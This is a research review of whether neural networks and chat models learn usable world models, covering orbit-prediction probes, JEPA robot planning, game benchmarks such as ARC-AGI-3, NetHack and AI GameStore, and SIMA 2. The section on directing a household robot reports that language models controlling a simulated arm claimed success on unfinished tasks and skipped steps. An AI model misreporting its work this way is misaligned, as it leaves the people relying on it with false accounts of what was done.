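In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by asking whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force law that explains them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and his law also covers things that Kepler's description doesn't.

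Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network of 109 million parameters on the planets' positions, written as tokens. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further on a small number of true forces and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, though this should have been easy if it had learned the law of gravity, since the force follows directly from masses and distances. The researchers used software to search for the formula that best fitted those predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different nonsensical formulas. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a planet's mass and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple program that was given the true masses and positions.

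They also tested Othello networks. These almost always chose legal moves, but when one had to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. It had apparently kept little more of the board than it needed to choose a legal move. A probe can miss this because it detects information in the network whether or not the network uses it for new tasks.

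The same experiments also produced a more encouraging result for transfer. Vafa and colleagues gave networks a new task, deciding which player had more pieces on the board. A network that started from scratch was right 75% of the time, while one that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time. So even an incomplete picture of the board helped a lot with a related task. Language models may help robots in the same way, by supplying knowledge that is patchy but better than nothing.

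None of these networks had trained on ordinary text. In a smaller trial covering five solar systems, Vafa and colleagues gave three chat models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, then asked for the other forces. The models' training text covers Newtonian physics, but most of their answers were poor, and the formulas fitted to those answers were again wrong. However, the prompt didn't identify the values as forces, so the models first had to guess what they were predicting. The trial therefore tested whether they would think of using Newton's law without showing whether they could apply it when asked.

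Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to how Vafa's team had encoded positions. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant ones, so the network had to learn the layout of space from scratch and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead and added the training noise described above. They then varied how many earlier positions the network received. It fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, when given 100 positions, but computed forces when given only two, and a probe could read these forces from its activity almost perfectly.

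The same kind of network can learn either Kepler's physics or Newton's, depending on how it trains. This suggests that the failure was not inherent in such networks, but the fix is hard to copy. Liu and colleagues gave the network only two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need no more, and a chatbot can't work with only two tokens of context. The version that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits better over long stretches, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured it. The researchers used probes to show that the forces were present in the network, but they didn't test whether it would use them for a new task.

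Other results from 2026, on language models themselves, also suggest that a model can have information without using it. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) tested models on mazes written in different formats, since a model that understands the layout should do equally well in all of them. Most models failed unless the prompt explicitly told them to reason. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes language models as "often reactive rather than truly predictive". *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Lepori and colleagues that a model may be unable to use the representation it has built from its prompt when it makes later predictions. As the title indicates, a few worked examples can get it to do so. If that holds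 for agents, a better harness could bring out abilities that a model already has, and failure in a game would be weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

### How a JEPA learns and plans

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. It came out of the difficulty of predicting video pixel by pixel. A network can't predict exactly where each leaf on a tree will be in the next frame, so it produces a blurry average of the possibilities. A JEPA instead predicts a summary of the scene, which can include the path of a moving ball and leave out the leaves.

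Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. In the first, they hid parts of video clips. One network, the encoder, turned the visible parts into lists of numbers. A second, the predictor, used these to predict the numbers the encoder would give for the hidden parts. If the encoder gave the same numbers for everything, every prediction would be right but useless. To prevent this, the researchers took the correct answers from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. This stage used no action data or text.

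In the second stage, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings, which included failed attempts and had no task labels. The predictor learned to predict the next scene from the current scene and a movement of the gripper, which made the system a world model.

To carry out a task, the robot needs a photograph of the desired result. It then repeats these steps:

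1. The encoder turns the camera image and the goal photograph into numbers.
2. The system proposes 800 random movements, and the predictor estimates where each would lead.
3. The system keeps the movements that lead closest to the goal and proposes new ones similar to them, for ten rounds.
4. The robot makes the best movement and looks again.

Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories, neither of which was in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared V-JEPA 2 with Octo, a 2024 robot model that learns to copy recorded movements. Octo had trained on more than a million robot recordings, and then on the collection from which V-JEPA 2's 62 hours were taken.

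| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the empty gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These results are impressive for so little robot data, and they weaken Goldberg's assumption that a robot needs as much of it as a chatbot needs text. Ordinary video seems to have taught the network enough about moving objects that it needed only 62 hours of robot data, at least for simple movements. The exact percentages are less reliable, because a score of 80% in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 94%. The robot also did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, although the first task includes the second.

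People did part of the work as well. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two extra photographs of intermediate stages and fixed in advance how long the robot would spend on each. They also moved the camera around by hand until they found a position that worked. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, which is slower than many chat-model agents playing games. (A rival world model that generates video, Nvidia's Cosmos, took four minutes per movement and never managed to pick up and place anything.)

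The robot trials don't settle whether models learn more about the physical world from video than from text, because neither competing system was built on a large chat model. Another of the team's tests, in which a system is shown video of someone cooking and has to predict what the person will do one second later, comes closer to answering that question. V-JEPA 2's top five predictions included the correct action 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for PlausiVL, which is built on a language model and has eight times as many parameters. This is decent evidence that training on video prepares a model better than training on text for predicting movement over the next second.

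It provides little evidence about planning a whole meal. Assran and colleagues treat text and video as complementary. They connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos, and they want future robots to accept goals in words instead of photographs. A robot built that way would contain a language model even if LeCun is right about how it should learn to move.

### What AMI Labs has shown

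LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence. In March 2026 the company announced it had raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company then had neither a product nor a research result of its own. The chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said not to expect a product in three months, because the work starts with fundamental research.

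In May 2026, LeCun and two academic co-authors published a proof about LeJEPA, a version of JEPA (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof*, 2026). Under strict conditions, the network is guaranteed to recover the quantities that govern a scene, such as an object's position and speed, from raw images. Vafa's orbit predictor failed to recover such quantities. The guarantee requires that the quantities follow a bell curve and that the training data cover the possible situations roughly evenly.

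The paper tests the second condition on a simulated arm with two joints. When the training images showed the arm in evenly spread positions, the network recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the images came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never rose above 0.5, because such an arm keeps returning to the same few positions. This complicates both Goldberg's plan and LeCun's, since a working robot is always pursuing a goal. A second paper from LeCun's group, published the same week, found that current world models are brittle.

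In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president of world models, who co-wrote V-JEPA 2, told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing products. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, includes his remarks and mentions partnerships in manufacturing and medicine but no robot trial. For now, the robot evidence for LeCun's approach comes from work he and his colleagues did at Meta.

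## Chat models tested in interactive environments they were not trained for

A direct way to test whether a chat model can act is to connect it to an environment it was not trained to act in and let it try. The results seem to conflict. On one set of turn-based puzzles, the best score rose from under 1% to over 60% within six months in 2026. In the same year, leading models failed to follow a rope through a picture and made almost no progress in many simple phone games. These tests also differed greatly in how much of the task was handled by the harness, the software that connects the model to the environment. Several research teams changed one part of a harness and kept the rest fixed, which helps to locate the cause of failure.

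### Puzzles that wait for the player

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 2D games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar problems. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and must experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning. The game waits for each move. A model receives the grid as numbers that give the exact colour and position of every cell. A model that needs more actions than people do gets only partial credit.

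The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the benchmark's games, whereas the best model at its release in March, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The foundation reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. On the same day as the September result, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness.

This rise is evidence that a chat model can learn to act in an unfamiliar environment. It is weaker evidence that the ability came from text. Outsiders can't check whether the newer models were trained to act in similar games, and if they were, some of the improvement comes from that training.

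In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared how eight openly available reasoning models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, and 32 people learned twelve grid games. The models received each position as text that gave the colour and place of every object but not its function. They could reread all their earlier moves and reasoning. Most models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. A conventional game-playing network that learned each game from scratch needed orders of magnitude more steps.

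People solved 75% of the levels and the models solved between 11% and 65%, but the conditions differed. People had 60 seconds per level and played while lying in a brain scanner. The models had a limit on steps rather than time, and their prompt included general hints about grid games.

The models made less use of what they had learned than people did. When people won a level again, they took a median of 32 steps, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some of the smaller models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning. Still, when the better models received the state of a small, unfamiliar world as clean text, working out its rules was not their main obstacle.

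### Looking at a picture more than once

An agent in a 3D world has to work out that state from pictures. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, tested this ability with ActiveVision, a set of 85 questions about realistic images. One requires tracing a rope from a green "S" through all its crossings and listing the labels along the way. Another requires counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial view. Answering requires looking at many places in turn, as acting does, but the image never changes, so this is not an interactive environment.

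The models received the image and the question and had no tools. GPT-5.5 answered nine of the 85 questions correctly, and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered seven. Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding, answered three. Three people working unaided averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per question. GPT-5.5 got two questions right without seeing any image.

When models counted items, they missed a larger share if there were more of them. When they listed the things along a path, they usually went wrong within the first two steps, and no model got a whole path right in any of 18 runs. When GPT-5.5 compared two panels at its higher reasoning settings, it missed every real difference. Longer reasoning barely helped. Going from no reasoning to the maximum raised GPT-5.5's correct answers from two to nine, while its cost per question rose almost a hundredfold.

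Current models convert an image into a fixed sequence of tokens before they reason. In principle they can look again by shifting their attention among those tokens. The test can't show whether the conversion loses the necessary detail or the model fails to return to it, but either would handicap an agent.

With only 85 questions, nine correct answers are compatible with a true success rate of about 6% to 19%, so the order of the models is weak evidence of which is better. The gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues used an image generator to redraw exact diagrams as the test images, which could have introduced errors, but people's near-perfect scores suggest that it rarely did. They ran the test before OpenAI released Astra.

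### Games with the clock stopped

The earlier timing experiments suggested that slowness causes many failures in live games. If slowness were the only cause, models should play well when the game waits for them.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 casual games. They had a language model rebuild popular titles from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam as simplified browser games. For comparison, 106 people played ten games each, for two minutes per game. The models also played for two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second. During each pause, the model received a description of the game, recent screenshots and its own notes, and chose key presses for each fifth of the next second.

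The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. Ying and colleagues combined the games with a geometric mean, which gives total failures a lot of weight. For example, a model that reaches 25% of the human median in two-thirds of the games and 1% in the rest has a geometric mean of about 8.6%, although its ordinary average is 17%. The real results were roughly similar. The models made some progress in most games, usually reaching 10–30% of the human level, but made almost none in the remaining 30–40% of games.

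The models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based strategy games as on the rest, so reaction speed doesn't explain the gap. Three people had rated how much each game relies on each of seven abilities, and the models did worst where memory, planning and working out the rules mattered most. Games that require one of these abilities often require the others too, so the ratings suggest causes but don't show how much each contributes. The models came close to human scores only in games that relied heavily on a single ability.

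*A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) covers many games but measures progress less precisely. Its collection, PlaySuite, has 5,734 games, mostly by independent developers and some of them in 3D. Fourteen fairly small open models received screenshots and sent key presses and mouse actions, and the game paused while they computed. Several of these models had been trained to operate computers, but none had been trained for these games. Because the games have no common score, another model rated progress from recordings on a scale from 0 to 4. Its ratings fell within one level of a human rater's 90% of the time, compared with 93% between two human raters.

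On the larger of two groups of games, the most successful model entered a new area or raised its score in only 19.5% of its runs. Varghese and colleagues did not measure how far people would get. On the smaller group, letting the models act nine times as often raised the average rating only from 0.86 to 0.93. One model kept pressing "d" although the instructions named the arrow keys and the screen was not changing.

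The PlaySuite tests also show that the memory a harness provides helps only if the model can use it. Adding a record of recent moves lowered the average result, and a record of ten moves lowered it more than a record of three. But Gemma 4 26B, the strongest model with such a record, improved from 0.71 to 1.02 on the larger group.

These results seem to conflict with those of Aggarwal and Welleck, who found that Astra rose from 9% to 75% in small games when the clock stopped. The most likely explanation is that the models differ. Ying and colleagues tested models from 2025, and those in PlaySuite are much smaller than Astra. Extra time does little for a model until it can read the screen correctly and understand the rules. If this explanation is right, speed becomes the main obstacle only after a model has overcome the others, and Astra seems to have made more progress on those than its predecessors.

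### Programs that play the game

*Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested current chat models through their strongest skill, writing code. In its test, PlayScriptBench, a model tries out a browser game and then writes a program that plays it at full speed. The 16 games include Tetris, Snake and Flappy Bird. Most of the 13 models were mid-range versions, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, rather than their companies' best.

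One part of each program reads the screen, and another decides what to do, so the researchers could replace the screen-reading part with a correct one of their own and see how much the result improved. They scored strategy in each game from 0, the worst result among the models, to 1, the best.

| Strategy score | Correct screen reading supplied | Model's own screen reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.255 | 0.013 |
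| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.600 | 0.052 |

The code GPT-5.6 Luna wrote to read the screen was 79% accurate. The remaining errors matter because a game-playing program relies on the same few details many times a second, and one wrong position can end the run. Errors also grew from one part of the program to the next. In the game Knife Hit, the code that read the screen was 74% accurate, but the functions built on it were only 3% accurate.

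Even with correct screen reading, no model's program averaged more than one point in Flappy Bird, so faulty perception was not the only problem. The normalised scores compare the models only with one another, and Tong and colleagues report no human results. Their experiment therefore provides more evidence about why the models failed than about how far they were from competent play.

### Single commands and ready-made skills

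In NetHack, an old computer game, the player descends through more than 50 levels of a randomly generated dungeon to fetch an amulet and bring it back to the surface. A simple action can take several commands. To throw a dagger, the player enters the throw command, picks the dagger from the inventory and chooses a direction.

Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, used NetHack to measure how much the set of available actions matters. The models read a description of the surroundings and a map made of typed characters, with no images. In one condition they chose single game commands, and in the other they chose from 78 skills, such as exploring the level or fighting a monster. Each skill is a prewritten program that carries out the individual steps. GPT-5 played 32 games in each condition.

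| GPT-5 in NetHack | Single commands | Ready-made skills |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1.78% | 4.64% |
| Average deepest level | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Games that reached level 4 | 3% | 84% |
| Computing cost per game | $50.41 | $6.44 |

The progress figure uses records of human games to estimate how often people who got as far as the model went on to win. So even with skills, GPT-5 was far from winning.

Since the model, the game and the descriptions stayed the same, the improvement must come from the change in actions. Much of GPT-5's trouble was turning an intention into a long series of correct small steps. Poor vision cannot be the reason, because GPT-5 received the state as text. The harness may have made matters worse by keeping only the last five turns in view, which is little history for exploring a maze.

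The language models also differed more when they had skills to call on. With single commands, none of the 14 models in the study got past level 1.6 on average, and GPT-5 got little deeper than models a small fraction of its size. With skills, the averages ranged from 1.2 to 5.7, and the larger models usually did better. Better language models therefore explored the dungeon much better only when other software handled the movement. This supports the claim that future agents will contain a chat model as their planner more than it supports the claim that skill with text carries over to detailed control.

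Ready-made skills have gaps too. In one game, a guard in a vault told GPT-5 to drop its gold, and no skill did that. GPT-5 could also use single commands in that game, so it used them to drop the gold and walk out, then returned to the skill for exploring. Across the 14 models, agents with both kinds of action made 95% as much progress as agents with skills alone.

### Directing a household robot

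Some robot tests divide the work similarly. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had chat models direct a robot vacuum cleaner on errands related to delivering butter in an office. The robot had no arm, and software handled its driving, so the test measured the model's judgement rather than its control of movement. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people averaged 95%. The models had particular trouble planning routes with several stages and understanding what the people around the robot expected. Extra training in reasoning about physical scenes did not raise the score.

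In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) further simplified the robot's job. They had language models control a simulated robot with an arm, in a home with a kitchen and a living room. One tool listed the nearby objects directly from the simulator, so the model needed no camera. Another attached an object to the arm once the arm was close enough. The tasks were to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf, and to swap two items.

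The models could complete structured tasks and sometimes changed their plans after a failure. But they also reported success when a task was unfinished, or left out steps in a sequence. Errors in vision or grasping can't explain these mistakes, because the tools handled both. The mistakes matter in a real home because a robot that wrongly records a task as finished will not try again.

### Does a harness-assisted score belong to the model?

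The same Astra model received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. It scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, the material a model can draw on at any one time. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test can no longer measure improvement. The foundation uses the 62.7% score when it compares models.

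The harness had a large effect in ActiveVision too. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with coding agents, which could write and run programs to analyse each image.

| Correct answers out of 85 | No tools | As a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 21 |

Code helped most with comparing shapes, because a program can cut out one shape and measure it against another. It helped much less with following lines. Of the 25 line-following questions, GPT-5.5 got one right, Opus 4.8 got three and Fable 5 got ten. In one maze, an agent's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path. The agent looked at the program's marked-up picture and accepted the wrong route. Even when using code, the agent still needed to see well enough to check the result. The agents also took 12 to 15 minutes per question, which is far too long for most uses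 in a moving world.

Whether the model alone deserves credit for such a score depends on what the harness adds. Context management contains no knowledge of the puzzles and should help with any long task. Code that the model writes for itself is its own work. But the NetHack skills already contain a way to explore a dungeon and fight its monsters, and the Gemini agents that beat Minecraft had similar help from a plugin that found their routes. In these cases, the model and the programmers share the credit.

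The right comparison also depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to learn what a product can do, the test should count everything that comes with it, including a harness from the same company. Testing whether a better language model is a better actor requires putting both models in the same harness and letting them use the controls a person would use. For that second purpose, 62.7% is the more informative figure for ARC-AGI-3, though the benchmark's simple moves demand very little control.

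In *GameHorizon Suite*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that well-known demonstrations, such as those of Claude and Gemini playing Pokémon, can't be compared because they used custom harnesses. They gave 47 models the same multiple-choice questions about recordings from 21 big-budget games, including questions about which action comes next. The models were worse at planning future actions than at choosing the current one. In a smaller live-play test, models that answered better also tended to play better, which suggests that the questions measure something relevant. The questions can't replace live play, however, because a model that picks the right action from a list doesn't have to carry it out or deal with its consequences.

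### Why scores rose on puzzles and stayed low elsewhere

The tests that report human results differ in what they left to the model.

| Test | What the model received | What it had to do | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | The exact contents of a grid | Discover the rules, choose one move at a time | 62.7% | Can solve every game |
| Grid games of Botos and colleagues | Colours and positions as text | Discover the rules, choose one move at a time | 65% | 75% |
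| ActiveVision | One realistic image | Find and follow details in the image | 10.6% | 96.1% |
| AI GameStore | Screenshots and a description of the game | Read the screen, choose keys for each fifth of a second | 8.5% of the human median | 100% by definition |

The high scores come from tests that give the model exact information, treat each decision as a complete move and wait for the model to make it. Scores are low when the model has to find the information in pictures or break its plan into many small actions. This comparison mixes different games and models, so experiments that changed one thing and kept the model fixed are stronger evidence. Correct screen reading raised strategy scores more than tenfold in PlayScriptBench, and ready-made skills more than doubled GPT-5's progress in NetHack.

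A second explanation is that the tests were run at different times. Astra got the best result on ARC-AGI-3, but it was not among the models tested in ActiveVision, AI GameStore, PlaySuite or the NetHack study. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles also looked almost impossible for the models available in March. The low scores on the other tests may be just as short-lived, and Astra's 75% in paused games suggests that some of those scores are already out of date.

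Both explanations could be partly right. Running Astra or a later model on ActiveVision and AI GameStore through the original harnesses would help test them. A score still around 10% would point to a lasting weakness in perception and detailed control, while a rise like the one on ARC-AGI-3 would suggest that these abilities also improve, but later than the rest.

These tests provide little evidence about how chat models would perform in live 3D worlds. Most of the games are two-dimensional, and nearly all of them wait for the model to act. PlaySuite includes 3D games, but it pauses them and tested only small models. In the SIMA Team's 3D games, two unmodified Gemini models from 2025 scored only 3.2% and 7.0%. Those models are now old, but a newer model's high score on a turn-based grid is not evidence that it would do much better in the SIMA Team's games.

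## Training a language model to act in virtual 3D worlds

The SIMA Team tested two unmodified Gemini models in 3D games, and both failed almost every task. The team also trained the smaller model, Gemini Flash-Lite, to act. The resulting agent, SIMA 2, succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced players. The team concluded that the ability to act does not emerge from training on text and images, and that a language model can learn to act without losing its ability to reason. Results from 2026 qualify the first conclusion, and the team's own figures qualify the second.

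### How SIMA 2 plays

SIMA 1, which the team presented in 2024, followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in a range of games. Its image component was pretrained, but SIMA 1 learned language from scratch, so its vocabulary was limited to the words people had used to annotate its gameplay recordings. It could not write or reason in words.

SIMA 2 is a Gemini model that reads the screen, thinks and acts in a single stream of text and images. *SIMA 2* describes a loop with three steps:

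1. The harness adds the latest frame from the game to a history of recent frames, instructions and the model's own earlier text.
2. The model writes text in a fixed format, which can contain reasoning, a remark to the user, actions or all three.
3. A program turns the action part into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements, and sends them to the game.

The agent can use 96 keys and gets no hidden information from the game, such as its own coordinates. It therefore has to see and steer for itself, which a plugin did for the Gemini agents that beat Minecraft. The team chose Flash-Lite over the more capable Gemini Pro, and kept the agent's memory short, because an agent in a moving world has to respond quickly.

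Most of the training data came from people playing in seven commercial games, including Valheim and No Man's Sky, and three research environments. Some people played alone and later described what they had been doing. Others worked in pairs, one giving live instructions and the other carrying them out. The pairs produced cleaner data because the instructions caused the actions, whereas a description written later may not match what the player had in mind. The team then cut the recordings into short stretches with one instruction each.

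These recordings show what people did but not why. To connect reasoning with action, the team picked a fairly small number of good recordings and had Gemini Pro add the thoughts and remarks of a player who could see only what was on the screen at that moment. The team calls the results bridge data. Some of them show the player standing still after finishing a task, so that the agent learns to stop. Throughout this stage, the team also mixed in ordinary Gemini training data without gameplay, and found this crucial for keeping the model's original abilities.

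The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from rewards. Each task consisted of a saved moment in a game, an instruction and a program that could check the result. The agent tried the task and received a reward if its result passed the check. People suggested most of the tasks, and the team dropped any that a person couldn't finish within the time limit.

### Results in familiar games

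The team tested the agents on new tasks in the ten environments from training. It used programs to check success where it could, for instance by reading a message on the screen. For the other tasks, five people watched each recording and judged whether the task had been completed. By either method, SIMA 2's average success rate was about double SIMA 1's and not far below that of people who had already played the games.

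The time limits make the gap between the agent and people look smaller than it is. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and people often ran out of time because they were slow to start, the equipment lagged or the controls were awkward. They did better without the limits. Speed is a strength, but matching a person's score under a three-second limit does not show that the agent understands the game as well as the person does.

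The results also varied by skill. SIMA 2 nearly matched people at using objects and moving them around, but was clearly worse at gathering resources and fighting. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly, then chase the deer if it runs. The team attributes the weakness in combat partly to the fine movements it requires. Moravec's paradox would lead one to expect a language model to lack this kind of skill, although people also found these tasks hard within the time limits.

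### New games

The action training excluded two games, ASKA and Minecraft. ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, first went on sale in June 2024, so Gemini's training text probably contained little about it. People have written a great deal about Minecraft, so success there could come from combining facts learned from text with controls learned in other games, which is the kind of transfer at issue.

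SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's in both ASKA and Minecraft. In Minecraft, it succeeded at least once at 26 of the 50 types of task in the test, while SIMA 1 did so at only two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. The team also recruited people who had played other video games but never these two. On their first attempts, they succeeded in about 32% of a sample of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks. The team takes this as a sign that the agent is approaching the level of a person new to the game.

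The team used only first attempts because people learned the controls and the layout within two or three tasks and were then no longer beginners. The comparison therefore includes only people's weakest performance. SIMA 2 did not learn during play in this way, and its memory is short. The team warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison because people tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to search in the wrong places.

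Two further tests were not scored, so they show that SIMA 2 can sometimes do a task but not how often it succeeds. In The Gunk, an adventure game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device, a person guided the agent through the first 15 to 20 minutes with conversational instructions. The agent had never used such a device, but it read the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen and worked out that it had to hold down the left mouse button. In photorealistic streets and landscapes generated by Google's Genie 3, it found its way to places and objects that the user named.

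### How much of the gain came from Gemini

Adding a language model was only one of several changes that could explain the improvement from SIMA 1 to SIMA 2. SIMA 2 also had a different vision system, recordings from an additional game, bridge data and practice with rewards, and it could reason before it acted. The team didn't report giving the same action training to a network that started from random numbers instead of Gemini, which would isolate the language model's contribution. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that building an agent on a pretrained model does not by itself demonstrate transfer.

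Some smaller findings are more informative than the overall scores. SIMA 2 followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin although all the gameplay data was in English, an ability it could only have got from Gemini. It also went to the red house when a user asked for the one coloured like a ripe tomato, and chopped down a tree when sent axe and tree emojis.

These examples do show transfer, but mostly in working out what the user wants. Once the agent knows that the red house is its goal, it can walk there with skills that it could have learned from the recordings alone. The suction device example shows a little more, because the agent learned from reading which button to hold. None of these examples shows that a language model makes an agent better at aiming or at chasing a deer.

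### Acting without action training

The team gave the unmodified Gemini models the same programmatically checked tasks in the ten training environments. Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of them and Pro at 7.0%, even though the team had put considerable effort into prompts to get the models to write actions in the right format. The team concluded that competent action is "not an emergent property of current large-scale pretraining" on language and images.

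That is a broad conclusion to draw from two models from one company. The team also doesn't state whether the games paused while the models computed. If the games kept running, a slow model would fail a three-second task even if it chose the right actions.

Newer chat models have done far better in a 3D game. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the games company Roblox and Pennsylvania State University, tested three of them on OpenHA, a set of short Minecraft tasks. The study compared these models with agents that had received action training, including its own agent, Script2Play. Script2Play is a small Qwen vision-language model that learned from 150 hours of Minecraft and Roblox played by programs rather than people.

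| Success rate in OpenHA | Moving and gathering | Menus and crafting | Combat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 80.7% | 96.0% | 71.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 68.7% | 84.9% | 69.4% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.9% | 80.6% | 53.1% | 68.9% |
| Script2Play | 63.9% | 66.4% | 78.6% | 69.6% |
| Game-TARS, about 22,000 hours of gameplay data | 72.0% | 55.4% | 66.1% | 64.5% |

Two of the three chat models performed better on average than every agent with action training. Their lead was largest in menus, where reading matters most. In combat, the much smaller Script2Play performed best.

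These numbers suggest that a chat model can act without being trained on gameplay, but they don't prove it, because the companies may already have trained these models in games. Liu and colleagues also don't describe how they connected the chat models to Minecraft or whether the game paused while the models chose their actions. The task would be much easier if, for example, the connection let a model call up a crafting recipe by name instead of moving a mouse to the right squares.

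The same study includes results from OmniGameArena, whose games are less familiar than Minecraft and run in a different engine, the software that draws a game and applies its physics. It covers five 3D games in which the player has to follow instructions, and the games pause while a model computes. On a scale where 1 is the best possible score, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 0.473, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.463, and NitroGen, an agent trained on 40,000 hours of human play in other games, averaged 0.064. So chat models from the first half of 2026 could play unfamiliar 3D games moderately well when the games paused for them to compute. However, games that depend on instructions favour an agent that understands language, and pausing removes one of the main difficulties of acting.

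The SIMA Team's conclusion therefore fits its own models and games, but it may no longer hold for chat models in general. Repeating the team's test with Gemini 4 Argon, using the same tasks and harness, would show how much has changed.

Action training can still make a large difference. Without such training, a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters averaged 0.106 in OmniGameArena. Script2Play, built on a Qwen3.5 model about a hundredth of that size, averaged 0.640, the highest score in the comparison. None of its training took place in these games or their engine.

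Training can also teach a model where to look, which models did poorly in the ActiveVision test. Li, Wang and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Think and Explore in 3D World*, had a Qwen model answer questions about scanned rooms, such as which of two objects is larger. The model saw one view at a time and could move the camera before answering. They first trained it on 5,712 demonstrations, then rewarded it mostly for correct final answers, without telling it which views to visit. Compared with the original model, it improved by 0.6% on questions that the first view could answer and by 16.3% on those that required extensive exploration, so it had evidently learned to look around. The task was much simpler than playing a game, though, because nothing in the rooms moved and the camera could pass through walls.

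### What action training costs

A network trained on a new kind of data can lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Earlier work found that training a language model on actions alone can destroy its ability to hold a conversation. The SIMA Team therefore compared SIMA 2 with the original Gemini model on three written tests. The percentages are changes relative to the original model's score.

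| Change in score | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The paper doesn't give the original scores. If the model had solved 80% of the mathematics problems before training, for example, it would solve about 60% after supervised training and 68% after both stages.

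The team calls the losses "minor". That is fair for the 4% loss in programming, but not for the loss of a quarter of the score in mathematics or a fifth in science. Companies present smaller gains than these as reasons to switch to a new model. All three losses are perhaps minor compared with a model losing its ability to converse. The team also reports no significant further loss from reinforcement learning, but the programming loss doubled and the science loss grew, while the mathematics score partly recovered. Some of that recovery may be chance, since the AIME has only 15 problems per paper.

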